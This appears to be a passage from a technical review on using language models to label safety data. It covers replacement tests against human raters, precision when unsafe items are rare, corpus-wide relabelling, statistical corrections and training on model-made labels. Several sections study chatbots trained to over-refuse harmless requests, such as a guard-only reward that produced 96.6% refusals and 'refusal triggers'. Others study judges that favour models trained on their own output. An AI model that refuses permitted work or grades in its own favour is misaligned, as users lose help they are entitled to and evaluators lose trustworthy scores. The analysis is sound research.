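Trying several prompts and reporting the best one makes a model more likely to pass, even if none of the prompts is good enough. An inadequate model with a 5% chance of passing on each of five prompts would have a 23% chance of passing at least once if the results were independent. The real increase would be smaller because the prompts are tested on the same items, so their results are not independent.

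The 47.3% figure and the four passes on DICES-350 were selected from results for up to five prompts. Omar and colleagues prove that, with enough items, an inadequate model passes at most 5% of the time, but their proof assumes that the model and prompt were chosen independently of the test data, so it doesn't cover these results. Some of the increase from 35.3% to 47.3% is probably real, since a better prompt can improve labels. A majority vote over three prompts, which requires no selection afterwards, gave a pass rate of 41.3%.

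Baumann and colleagues show that choosing among models and prompts can produce false findings in social science. They used 18 models and a few paraphrased prompts to label data for testing hypotheses. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. They recommend recording the choice of model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried. For a replacement test, a developer can also choose the prompt using one set of items and run the test on another.

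### Errors that the model shares with the raters

No test based on human labels can detect a mistake that the model and the raters share, and AltRA-Test can even give a better result to a model that makes it. If the policy allows people to open a dead relative's diary but raters mark such requests unsafe, a model that also marks them unsafe would help preserve the panel's agreement, while a model that applied the policy correctly would lower it.

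Omar and colleagues simulated this by making annotators favour one particular wrong label when they erred. When the raters and the model shared this bias, only 2% of the models that made more errors than the raters passed. When only the raters had it, 2% of such models passed AltRA-Test and 18% passed the Alt-Test, while about one in ten of the better models failed AltRA-Test. These results are reassuring about models that make more mistakes than people, but they don't help a developer find the items that everyone got wrong.

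This problem arises in DICES-350, where the specialists and the crowd's majority disagreed on 34% of conversations. A model that passes the test on this dataset can stand in for a member of the crowd, but may be no better than the crowd at applying the company's policy. A variant of the Alt-Test addresses this by using a single expert's labels as the reference and comparing how well the model and non-experts match them. The specialists' labels in DICES-350 would make this test possible.

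### Low agreement and minority views

When human raters barely agree, a model can pass the test even if its labels are uninformative. Omar and colleagues simulated a model that assigned labels at random. It never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when alpha was below 0.05. They therefore recommend a minimum human alpha of 0.2.

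DICES-350 just meets that standard as a whole, but eight of its 13 groups don't. Alpha among white raters, for example, is 0.14. Gemma's passes in those groups are weaker evidence than its pass in the Latinx group. The Alt-Test has a related problem, because a model can pass by beating weak raters. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report agreement among the raters so readers can spot this.

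Even with adequate agreement, a pass mainly reflects the views of the largest group. Omar and colleagues simulated a pool of raters in which a larger and a smaller group disagreed about the correct labels. Models that followed the larger group usually passed. When that group dominated the pool, models that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if they made fewer errors by the smaller group's standards. This is appropriate if the developer wants one label that reflects what raters have in common, which is the purpose of the standard test.

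Omar and colleagues offer two variants for developers who want to preserve different views. The group-wise test, which they used on DICES-350, needs at least three labels per item from every group. Few projects could meet this requirement, since many collect only three to five labels per item in total. The equivalence variant doesn't require information about raters' groups. Like the Statistical Turing Test, it fails a model that makes the labels noticeably more uniform than human ones, but it needs much more data. With a slightly wider margin chosen for this variant, a simulated model exactly as error-prone as the raters passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300. Neither variant solves the problem of shared errors.

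### What a pass licenses

A pass on AltRA-Test only supports using the model, with the same prompt, in place of one typical rater from the same pool, on similar items and under the same policy. The loss of agreement should then be within the margin. If the raters were crowd workers, a pass doesn't justify replacing specialists, and a pass on English prompts doesn't extend to Telugu. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately and reporting how many the model passed.

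A policy change also requires a new test, because the old human labels followed the old policy. Raters would have to label a few hundred prompts under the new policy, including enough prompts affected by the change to influence the result.

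## Error rates when a whole corpus is tagged

A model can pass a replacement test on a few hundred prompts, but most of its flags on a whole corpus may still be false alarms. Test sets usually contain many unsafe items, but instruction data contain few, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many wrong flags across millions of safe items.

### Precision when unsafe items are rare

Suppose a guard model flags 90% of unsafe prompts and 5% of safe ones. The table shows what it would flag in a million prompts if those rates stayed the same.

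| Share of prompts that are unsafe | Unsafe prompts flagged | Safe prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 2% |

If 1% of prompts are unsafe, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half the flags to be right. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same problem at Pinterest. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. They therefore tune their labeling prompts to reduce false alarms first, as long as recall stays acceptable.

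The mix of items in a test set can make a useless labeller look passable. In *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which concerns money laundering, flagging every transaction as illicit gives a precision of 33.3% on a subset with two legitimate transactions for each illicit one, but only 0.123% on the full data.

Recall is 90% in every row of the table, but it becomes harder to measure as unsafe items get rarer, because the missed items are scattered among a very large number of safe ones that nobody has a reason to check.

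### Five passes over four million responses

The CompOrca labels show these effects on real instruction data. They record whether a response fulfils the request, not whether it is harmful. "Noncompliant" responses include safety refusals, but also replies that a passage doesn't contain the answer or that the model can't browse the internet. Noncompliant responses are rare, so they pose the same statistical problems as an uncommon safety tag.

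Glass and Miron used LongCat-2.0, a large open-weight model, to label all 4,233,923 responses in the OpenOrca dataset five times. For each response, they took the model's most likely label once and sampled four more labels with some randomness to test whether the first was stable.

Each of the five passes flagged 2.7% to 3.2% of the responses as noncompliant, and any two passes agreed on about 98% of the labels. But only 1.28% of the responses were flagged in all five, so 52% to 60% of each pass's flags were missing from at least one other pass.

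Glass and Miron then gave the same instructions to a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It agreed with all 2,000 sampled labels of unanimous compliance, but with only 19.5% of 2,000 unanimous flags. Most of these disagreements concerned replies saying that the supplied text didn't support an answer, which DeepSeek usually counted as compliant. The human annotators' codebook covered this case but the models' instructions didn't, which may explain much of the difference.

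People confirmed 86.7% of the flags they checked that both models supported. A developer who kept only the flags with this unanimous support would have lost more than three-quarters of all the correct flags.

### Reweighting the human sample

For the human check, Glass and Miron drew 150 responses with no votes for noncompliance, 150 with five, and 150 on which the passes had split. The annotator didn't see the votes.

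| Votes for "noncompliant" | Responses in the corpus | Noncompliant in the human sample | Estimated noncompliant responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,011,762 | 4 of 150 | 107,000 |
| One to four | 168,157 | 107 of 150 | 93,000 or more |
| Five | 54,004 | 130 of 150 | 46,800 |

The split sample covers the four vote counts about evenly, but the corpus doesn't, so 107 out of 150 doesn't estimate the rate for all split responses. The figure of 93,000 is based on the lowest rate at any vote count, 55.3%.

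On the two unanimous groups, the model and the annotator agreed on 146 + 130 = 276 of 300 responses, or 92.0%. Half of that sample consists of flagged responses, which make up only 1.3% of the unanimous labels in the corpus. Weighting each group by its real size gives:

agreement = (4,011,762 × 146/150 + 54,004 × 130/150) / 4,065,766 ≈ 97.2%

The same reweighting lowers kappa from 0.84 to 0.44, because of the base-rate effect described earlier.

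Precision stays at 86.7% because it depends only on the flagged group. Recall changes the most. In the raw sample, the model caught 130 of 134 noncompliant responses, or 97%. At corpus proportions:

recall = 46,800 / (46,800 + 107,000) ≈ 30%

This recall estimate is based on only four missed responses. Each represents about 26,700 responses in the corpus, while each sampled flag represents 360. The estimate would have been 37% with three misses and 26% with five. A 95% confidence interval for the miss rate gives a recall of about 15% to 53%. Glass and Miron warn against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

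The split responses are firmer evidence that unanimous flags miss noncompliant responses. The 30% figure excludes these split responses, an estimated 93,000 or more of which are noncompliant. Even if none of the four million responses with no votes were noncompliant, the unanimous flags would catch only about a third of all noncompliant responses. They are useful for finding clear examples but not for removing every noncompliant response.

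### A guard model on the same corpus

WildGuard, which can also label refusals, caught 94.1% of the noncompliant responses in the human sample. On the full corpus, it flagged 378,318 responses as noncompliant, seven times as many as were unanimously labelled noncompliant. Measured against the unanimous labels, its recall was 96.8% but its precision was only 19.5%. These figures imply that it flagged about 5% of the responses that all five passes had labelled compliant.

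The rate of noncompliance varies within the corpus, from 0.14% in one source collection to 2.06% in another. If WildGuard's error rates were the same in both, its precision would be under 3% in the first and about 27% in the second.

WildGuard's 19.5% precision is measured against LongCat's labels, which have errors too, so it probably understates how often WildGuard was right. If WildGuard caught all of the estimated 107,000 noncompliant responses that LongCat missed, its precision by human judgement could be as high as 57%.

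Keyword search, which many researchers use to detect refusals, did far worse. It looks for 13 stock phrases such as "I cannot", and on OpenOrca it had a precision of 12.6% and a recall of 6.3%. The phrases often appear in ordinary answers, and most noncompliant responses contain none of them.

### What repeated passes can fix

Running a model several times and taking the majority label reduces random variation. If a model flags a particular response 30% of the time, a majority of five passes has a 16% chance of flagging it. More passes bring the result closer to the model's usual label, even when that label is wrong.

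*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how much a judge's verdicts vary by repeating each judgement 50 times. On average, a verdict flipped in 14% of trials. By the paper's estimate, 100 comparisons judged once would contain about 14 wrong outcomes, and taking the majority verdict of 11 trials would reduce this to about five. These figures measure judges' consistency with themselves, so they don't show whether a judge's usual verdict is correct.

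On CompOrca's human sample, majority voting didn't help. The majority of five passes agreed with the human labels on 82.4% of the 450 responses, while the first pass alone agreed on 83.3%. This is because LongCat tended to label difficult cases compliant, and voting reinforced that tendency. When only one or two passes labelled a response noncompliant, the majority label was "compliant", but people judged the response noncompliant in 55% of cases with one such vote and 61% of cases with two.

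Dropping every response on which any pass disagreed raised agreement to 92.0% but cut the sample from 450 responses to 300. As with panels of different models, most of the improvement came from removing hard items.

The vote count is still useful for sorting. Flagging every response with at least one vote would catch an estimated 140,000 noncompliant responses, compared with 46,800 under the unanimous label, and about 63% of the flags would be correct. That may be better than the unanimous label for developers who only delete flagged items and have more data than they need.

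### Choosing which items people check

A random sample of 450 OpenOrca responses would have contained about six unanimous flags, too few to estimate precision. Stratified sampling avoids this by drawing separate random samples from groups within the corpus, such as flagged and unflagged items. The developer then reweights the results, as above.

Finer strata can make recall estimates less variable. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated 1,000 validation samples for a classifier of business interviews, drawing 60 items from each of ten bands of the model's predicted probability. Compared with random sampling, this reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014, but reduced that of the precision estimates only from 0.045 to 0.036.

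CompOrca's group with no votes would have suited such a split. WildGuard labelled 3,769,249 of those responses compliant and flagged or left undecided the other 242,513. If LongCat's misses are concentrated among the 242,513, checking a separate sample of 150 of them would have meant that each miss represented about 1,600 responses instead of 26,700.

But sampling suspicious items too heavily can make the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues sample content in proportion to its views and a risk score, and their samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. In a simulation, moderate use of the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as under the moderate setting, because a few low-risk items carried very large weights.

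### Correcting an estimated unsafe rate

Developers often want to know how much of a corpus is unsafe. In the first example, with 1% of prompts unsafe, the guard flags 5.85% of them, so its flag rate is almost six times too high. Human labels on a small sample can correct this. The usual formula, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to model judges, uses the model's sensitivity (another name for recall) and its specificity, the share of safe items it correctly passes:

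unsafe rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

unsafe rate = (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 1%

When unsafe items are rare, small errors in the specificity have large effects on their estimated share. If the specificity measured in the human sample were 94.5% instead of 95%, the estimate would drop to 0.4%, and at 94% it would be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero. Dobi and colleagues advise using most of the validation budget on items that turn out to be safe, since these determine the false-alarm rate.

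The formula also fails if the model flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports this case for a judge that caught only about a fifth of known problems. If such a judge flags nothing in a dataset, that is almost no evidence that the dataset is clean.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, doesn't need the two error rates. It uses a random sample with both human and model labels to measure how far the model's rate is from the human rate, then subtracts that difference from the model's rate on the whole corpus:

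unsafe rate = model's rate on corpus − (model's rate on sample − human rate on sample)

Suppose people check 2,000 random prompts from the corpus and find 22 unsafe (1.1%), while the guard flags 120 (6.0%). The guard's rate on this sample is 4.9 percentage points too high. If the guard flags 5.85% of the whole corpus, the corrected rate is 5.85% − 4.9% = 0.95%. The method works with any model, but a poor model makes the estimate less precise.

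### When the model's labels add information

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large random samples from the same population, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the formula, though it is not necessarily better than human labels alone. The table gives approximate margins of error for the guard example, in which the true rate is 1% and people label 2,000 of a million prompts.

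| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random sample, human labels only | ±0.44 |
| Random sample, sensitivity and specificity | ±1.13 |
| Random sample, prediction-powered inference | ±0.96 |
| Random sample, tuned prediction-powered inference | ±0.41 |
| 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged prompts, reweighted | ±0.23 |

Both basic corrections do worse than ignoring the guard, because its false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. The tuned version reduces the weight of the guard's labels to about 15% here and gains very little. Using the flags to choose which prompts people check works much better. But the 1,000 unflagged prompts would contain only about one unsafe prompt, so that advantage is as uncertain as CompOrca's recall estimate.

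Lee and colleagues derive how accurate a judge must be for their correction to beat human labels alone. If 1% of examples are unsafe, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need more than 99% on both. Comparing chatbot answers requires less accuracy, but none of the seven judges they tested on that task was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

The formula works better than prediction-powered inference when the human labels come from a dataset with a different base rate. If half the checked prompts were unsafe, the guard would flag 47.5% of them. Prediction-powered inference would then add 2.5 points to the share of the corpus that the guard flags, and estimate 8.35% instead of 1%. The formula would still give 1% if the guard's error rates were the same on both datasets. Those rates often differ, so drawing the human sample from the corpus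 itself is safer.

Sometimes a developer only needs to show that the unsafe rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit into a flag rate:

flag limit = false-alarm rate + (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × unsafe limit

For a limit of 2%, this gives a threshold of 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.02 = 6.7%. Their test then lowers the threshold to allow for uncertainty in the error rates, to about 5.9% if those rates are estimated from 2,000 random prompts. The example corpus, at 5.85%, would barely pass. In experiments that included SafeRLHF, the test beat human labels alone when the judge was accurate, though versions based on prediction-powered inference usually did better. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may be unreliable when failures are rare.

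### Corrected totals and uncorrected tags

Correcting an estimate with human labels makes it depend less on the model and more on the people who supplied the labels. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) estimated how much grant money US universities received for research. Eight ways of predicting the labels gave totals from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion, but after correction with 651 human-labelled texts, the totals were within $0.4 billion of one another. Changing which of three people supplied the human labels moved the total by $3.93 billion. A corrected safety estimate also depends on who labels the texts if raters disagree about the policy.

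Statistical correction can also hide real differences. When Baumann and colleagues tested hypotheses with model-labelled social science data, corrections reduced false findings to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A developer who uses such corrections to compare the unsafe rates of two data sources could miss a real difference.

None of these methods changes an individual tag. In the guard example, the developer may learn that about 10,000 of the million prompts are unsafe, but the dataset still has 49,500 safe prompts wrongly flagged and 1,000 unsafe prompts not flagged, and the developer can't tell from the corrected rate which prompts these are. Pinterest uses its model's labels only to measure how often people see content that breaks its rules, not to act against individual posts.

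## What training on model-made labels does

Most of the harm from wrong labels comes when a model trains on them. Human labels also contain errors, so the test of model-made labels is whether a model trained on them behaves differently from one trained on human labels.

### The ideal experiment

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, each with a response. People and an expert model separately label every item under the same written policy. The developer then trains two copies of the same starting model, one on each set of labels, with identical settings. Raters who did none of the labelling then judge both copies' responses to new prompts, without knowing which copy wrote each one. Some of the new prompts should be harmless but sound dangerous, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would look perfect.

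Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the result varies by chance. Training a third copy on a second human panel's tags would show how much the result depends on who does the labelling. The choice of labellers could matter a lot, since Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant found in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs* that human safety annotations contradict one another and that existing ways of combining them don't remove the contradictions.

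The existing studies each miss at least one of these conditions.

### Safer-Instruct

An early comparison favoured model-made data. Shi, Chen and Zhao (2023), in *SAFER-INSTRUCT*, built a set of preference pairs with GPT-4 as the expert model:

1. They collected harmful texts that people had written, such as hate speech and posts about illegal activities.
2. For each text, a model trained to work backwards wrote a request that could have prompted it.
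3. GPT-4 judged whether each request was safe to answer, and they kept only the unsafe ones.
4. GPT-4 wrote a preferred response to each request and then checked its own work. The original harmful text became the rejected response.

This produced 10,254 pairs. The researchers trained Alpaca, a small chatbot, on 9,000 pairs, half from this set and half for general helpfulness. They trained a second copy the same way on 9,000 pairs from HH, a dataset in which people had picked the better of two responses. They also tested Beaver, an Alpaca model that other researchers had trained on human-labelled data with a different method.

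GPT-4 and Claude 3 graded the responses to 900 prompts, a third of which came from Safer-Instruct's own data. The last two columns of the table exclude that third.

| Model | Safe, GPT-4 as judge | Safe, Claude 3 as judge | GPT-4, other prompts only | Claude 3, other prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 39.6% | 34.0% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Alpaca trained on HH | 71.8% | 65.9% | 83.9% | 78.1% |
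| Beaver | 69.9% | 67.1% | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| Alpaca trained on Safer-Instruct | 85.9% | 81.6% | 92.4% | 88.9% |

On all 900 prompts, the Safer-Instruct model beat Beaver by about 15 points. On the 600 prompts from other sources, it was level with Beaver and still beat the HH model, but by a smaller margin.

The labels may not explain the remaining lead, because the two datasets also contain different requests and responses. After the first of two training stages, in which the models only imitated preferred responses, the HH model was slightly safer (70.9% against 68.8%, with GPT-4 as judge). The Safer-Instruct model took the lead in the second stage, which uses the contrast between preferred and rejected responses. Shi and colleagues suggest that the two responses in an HH pair, which probably came from the same model, were too alike to provide much contrast. If so, the advantage came from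 how they built their pairs, and human labels on those pairs might have worked just as well.

In another version, every preferred response was the same one-sentence refusal. The model trained on that version scored 95.0% for harmlessness with GPT-4 as judge, higher than GPT-4 itself (86.3%). But this score doesn't measure how many reasonable requests a model refuses.

A later comparison also changed too much to isolate the effect of the labels. In *PKU-SAFERLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) had people and AI label the data together. Models trained on this data beat models trained on the human-labelled BeaverTails data in 87% to 92% of comparisons on harmlessness. But the new dataset also had different prompts, responses from newer models and 32% less garbled or unclear text, any of which could have helped.

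### A guard model as the reward

The experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* used model-made tags as rewards in reinforcement learning. The first reward, described earlier, depended only on the guard's tags. The second combined the guard's tags with a helpfulness score from another model:

- for an unsafe response, the helpfulness score or −10, whichever is lower
- for a refusal, the helpfulness score or −5, whichever is lower
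- for anything else, the helpfulness score

A refusal therefore usually scores higher than an unsafe response, but a safe answer of even modest quality scores higher still. In the flatmate's diary example, the best strategy is to suggest talking to the flatmate instead of only declining.

The table gives the results for a small Qwen model answering without visible reasoning. The last row is its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

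| | Before training | Guard only | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, according to WildGuard | 64.7% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
| Refusals | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 9.5% | 8.5% | 10.7% |

The guard-only model's mass refusals could have arisen even if every tag was correct. A refusal is safe, so the guard correctly tagged refusals as safe, and the reward did not penalize them. All the training prompts also came from harmful categories, so the model had no practice with harmless ones.

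The two judges almost agree about the guard-only model but differ by 11.6 points on the combined one. Refusals are much easier to judge than responses that engage with a harmful request without giving real help. The combined model's true safety rate is therefore less certain than it appears from the 98.1% figure.

With visible reasoning, the combined reward raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 13.7% to 16.6%. But scores fell from 55.9% to 51.2% on a test of scientific knowledge and from 65.6% to 63.5% on competition mathematics. Some of these changes may be noise.

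The experiment shows that training on model-made labels can make a chatbot much safer without making it refuse more often. It didn't include a version with rewards based on human labels, so it can't show whether human labels would have worked better.

### Guards trained on different labels

Guard models are easier to compare because they output a tag. Ghosh and colleagues tested their Aegis 2.0 guard against WildGuard. GPT-4 generated about 85% of WildGuard's training data. In Aegis 2.0, people labelled the conversations, and models labelled only some of the responses. The scores below are F1 on the unsafe class.

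| Test set | Aegis 2.0 guard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 0.868 | 0.819 |
| Aegis 2.0 responses | 0.866 | 0.835 |
| WildGuard prompts | 0.821 | 0.889 |
| WildGuard responses | 0.757 | 0.754 |
| XSTest responses | 0.883 | 0.947 |
| OpenAI moderation prompts | 0.770 | 0.721 |

On prompts, each guard did better on the test set from its own project. Ghosh and colleagues also count XSTest as in-domain for WildGuard. Only the OpenAI data are new to both guards, and the Aegis guard led by about five points on them. One dataset isn't enough to attribute that lead to the human labels, particularly as benchmark scores depend so much on how well a guard's policy matches the benchmark's. The guards also differ in base model, training method and amount of data.

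Ghosh and colleagues' comparison of response labels is better controlled because only the labels changed. When the human labels for whole conversations replaced labels from three language models, F1 fell from 0.753 to 0.511 on WildGuard's responses and from 0.789 to 0.521 on XSTest's.

The human raters labeled whole conversations and were never asked about the response alone, so the models didn't necessarily judge responses better than people would have. A guard model trained on the raters' labels learns to judge a response by its prompt. If it then sees 100 responses to unsafe prompts, 35 of them harmful, it will flag all 100, for a precision of 35%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.52.

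The prompt labels that Mishra and colleagues examined would be just as poor a substitute, since they agreed only weakly with two people's labels for the whole interaction (kappa was 0.24 with one person and 0.17 with the other).

*Paved with True Intents* comes closest to the ideal experiment. It used 1,275 prompts from WildGuard's data to which a set of classifiers gave a probability of harm between 35% and 65%. Six university students labelled the prompts without seeing the original labels. The researchers then trained one guard on each set of labels, keeping the prompts and training procedure the same. Replacing the original labels with the students' raised average F1 from 0.800 to 0.811.

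The gain is small given that 27.5% of the labels changed. It is about the size of the sampling error that the study reports for another of its guards, although testing the two guards being compared on the same items makes the estimate of their difference somewhat more precise. The students' kappa of 0.55 helps explain the result. If about half the prompts were harmful, two students would have disagreed on roughly 22% of them, so the original labels did not disagree with a student's much more often than another student's would have.

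Training on the labels also seems to have added little to the base model's ability. Gemma-3-12B, apparently the model used in this comparison, scored 0.802 without this training. Adding the students' one-sentence descriptions of what each user wanted raised the trained guard's score to 0.822, a gain as large as the one from better labels.

| Study | Trained model | Same items | Same training | Graded by |
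|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, against HH | chatbot | no | yes | GPT-4 and Claude 3 |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | chatbot | no human-labelled version | no human-labelled version | WildGuard and Qwen3-235B |
| Ghosh and colleagues, against WildGuard | guard | no | no | benchmark labels |
| Ghosh and colleagues, response labels | guard | yes | yes | benchmark labels |
| *Paved with True Intents* | guard | yes | yes | benchmark labels |

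None of these studies had independent people grade the trained models, and neither of the two with matched items trained a chatbot. The evidence so far gives no reason to think human labels are always better for training, but it can't rule out differences in what chatbots refuse.

### Random and systematic errors

Two sets of labels with the same number of mistakes can produce very different models. Suppose a labeller reverses each tag with probability e, regardless of what the item says. If a share p of some kind of prompt is really unsafe, the share tagged unsafe will be:

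tagged unsafe = e + (1 − 2e) × p

With an error rate of 20%, a kind of prompt that is unsafe 10% of the time is tagged unsafe 26% of the time, and one that is unsafe 90% of the time is tagged unsafe 74% of the time. A guard that learns these rates and flags anything above 50% will make the same decisions as one trained on perfect tags. The errors shrink the gap between the two kinds from 80 points to 48, so the guard needs more examples to tell them apart, but with enough data the errors largely average out.

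Now suppose the labeller makes fewer mistakes, but all of them come from tagging every request to open one's own locked diary as unsafe. The guard learns that such requests are unsafe because no training example contradicts this. More data from the same labeller will only make the guard more confident.

Random errors do more harm to chatbots than to guards, because a guard can apply a threshold, while a chatbot usually samples its responses. If a random 20% of the harmless requests in a chatbot's training data come with refusals, it may learn to refuse such requests about 20% of the time. Errors in one direction also don't cancel out. A labeller that misses 30% of unsafe items at random and never raises a false alarm makes the guard too lenient, because over 71% of prompts of a given kind must be unsafe before the labeller tags most of them as unsafe.

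Some training methods allow for random errors in preference pairs. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) describes an earlier method that assumes a small probability ε that each label is reversed:

loss = (1 − ε) × loss with the label as given + ε × loss with the label reversed

With ε at 0.1, the training target is 90% confidence in the preferred response instead of 100%, which limits the influence of any one wrong label. But ε is the same for every pair, so the method can't single out the diary requests. The 2025 paper instead bases the confidence for each pair on a reward signal, which helps only if the reward model doesn't make the same mistake as the labeller.

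A model's errors are probably more systematic than those of a large group of human raters, because one model applies the same biases to every item. Human errors can be systematic too, as Aegis 2.0's conversation labels show.

### From label to behaviour

If the labeller tags "I've lost the key to my own diary. How do I open it?" as unsafe and the developer pairs it with a refusal, the trained model may also refuse to help with a locked suitcase, because the two requests share much of their wording.

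Even correct labels can have this effect. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to "refusal triggers", the wording in training prompts that a model learns to associate with refusing. The request about the flatmate's diary deserves a refusal because of the words "without her finding out", but it also contains the harmless words "locked" and "open".

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* measured refusals in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, after safety training. The models resisted over 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts that sounded toxic rose above 20%. To explain this rise, the study estimated how much a training step on one prompt changes a model's response to another. The effect was particularly strong between toxic prompts and harmless ones that sounded toxic. Over-refusal appeared early in training.

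The remedy mentioned earlier is to add harmless requests that look dangerous. The Qwen developers did something similar for their guard model when they paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", so that it wouldn't treat "make" as a sign of danger. A labeller that reacts to surface wording labels the harmless request in such a pair as unsafe. The developer then deletes the examples that would have corrected the model, or trains the model to refuse them.

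Missed harms have the opposite effect, because the model learns to imitate any harmful response that passes the filter, such as one explaining how to read a flatmate's text messages. Preference pairs can also have this effect, even when they contain no obviously harmful text. In one pair that *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* describes, the rejected response was the refusal, so training on that pair would favour compliance. GPT-4o-mini judged 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH to be safe, so most HH pairs teach a model little about the difference between safe and unsafe responses.

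### Finding and correcting wrong labels

Models can also help find errors in existing labels. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, did this for labels of factual consistency, meaning whether a text agrees with its source. This isn't a safety task, but the labels are also yes or no. Four models, each with four prompts, relabelled 640 test items from four datasets. When the models' combined label differed from the original, two of the researchers reviewed the item without seeing either label.

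They found errors in 6% to 21% of the original labels, depending on the dataset. When the models were over 95% confident in a different label, the original was wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

They then took separate data, deleted or reversed the labels that conflicted with the models' confident predictions, and trained small classifiers on the result. Both changes improved performance by up to 4%. Reversing worked better than deleting when the models' confidence was high, probably because it kept more data. Doing the same to randomly chosen items didn't help, so the gains came from targeting likely errors.

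One model seems to have learned the errors in its training labels. DeBERTa-v3, a small model that Nahum and colleagues had trained on the original labels, was 76% accurate on the original test labels but only 73% on the corrected ones. If the four test sets counted equally, it must have repeated the original mistake on roughly six in ten of the corrected items. This suggests the mistakes were systematic, because the model could not have predicted random ones. After the correction, DeBERTa-v3 fell from second to eighth among nine models, while GPT-4 rose from third to first.

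The size of these changes is less certain, because the researchers reviewed only items where the combined models disagreed with the original label. Every correction therefore moved the test labels toward the models' answers. Mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators stayed in place, though correcting them would have lowered the scores of the models, including GPT-4, which was one of the four combined. The same bias probably favours the classifiers trained on corrected data, since the same models determined which training labels were changed.

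Safety projects now use similar checks at a much larger scale. For *DT-Guard* (2026), developers collected 1.9 million samples from public safety datasets and had GLM-5.1, a general model, label the intent, harm category and safety of each, in that order. They kept a sample directly if the new safety label matched the original. This check catches many careless errors, but not those that GLM-5.1 shares with the original labeller.

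The Qwen team found that correcting training labels with a teacher model raised their guard model's average F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the mode and on whether it was classifying prompts or responses. This modest gain is similar to the one from human relabelling in *Paved with True Intents*.

### When one model family labels and grades

In Safer-Instruct, GPT-4 selected the requests, wrote the preferred responses, checked them and then graded the trained chatbot. Any consistent error in its judgement could therefore go undetected at all four steps.

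Suppose 60 of 1,000 test prompts ask for help reading someone's text messages, and the labelling model marks these requests as safe. A chatbot trained on its labels helps with all 60. If the same model grades the chatbot, it passes those responses too, and the chatbot scores 100% instead of 94%. A chatbot trained on human labels that refuses all 60 also scores 100%, so the scores don't show that it is safer.

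A second judge can help show whether GPT-4 favours a model trained on its own data. The Safer-Instruct model led the HH model on harmlessness by 14.1 points with GPT-4 as judge and by 15.7 with Claude 3. GPT-4 therefore doesn't seem to have favoured the Safer-Instruct model, although the two judges may still share errors.

GPT-4 alone scored the models on helpfulness, giving the Safer-Instruct model 4.78 out of 10 and the HH model 3.03. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours models trained on its own output. They also note that the HH model often asked follow-up questions, which GPT-4 marks down but a person might welcome.

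An evaluation can also be circular in less obvious ways. Ghosh and colleagues chose the three models that labelled Aegis 2.0's responses partly because their labels correlated with WildGuard's, then tested the trained guard on WildGuard's test set. This may have widened the gap between the model-made and human labels in their experiment. The Qwen team avoided grading its chatbot with the guard that had supplied the rewards, but one of its two judges was a version of Qwen3-235B, a model that had helped label the guard's training data. That judge was the stricter of the two, so a related judge doesn't always inflate the score.

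*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) uses different models for labelling and grading. Qwen 3 32B grades the agents trained on GPT-5 mini's evaluations, and GPT-5 mini grades those trained on Qwen's. A developer could also have both models grade both sets of agents. If a chatbot leads by ten points when graded by the model that labelled its training data, but by four when graded by the other model, the first grader's preference probably accounts for about six of the ten points.

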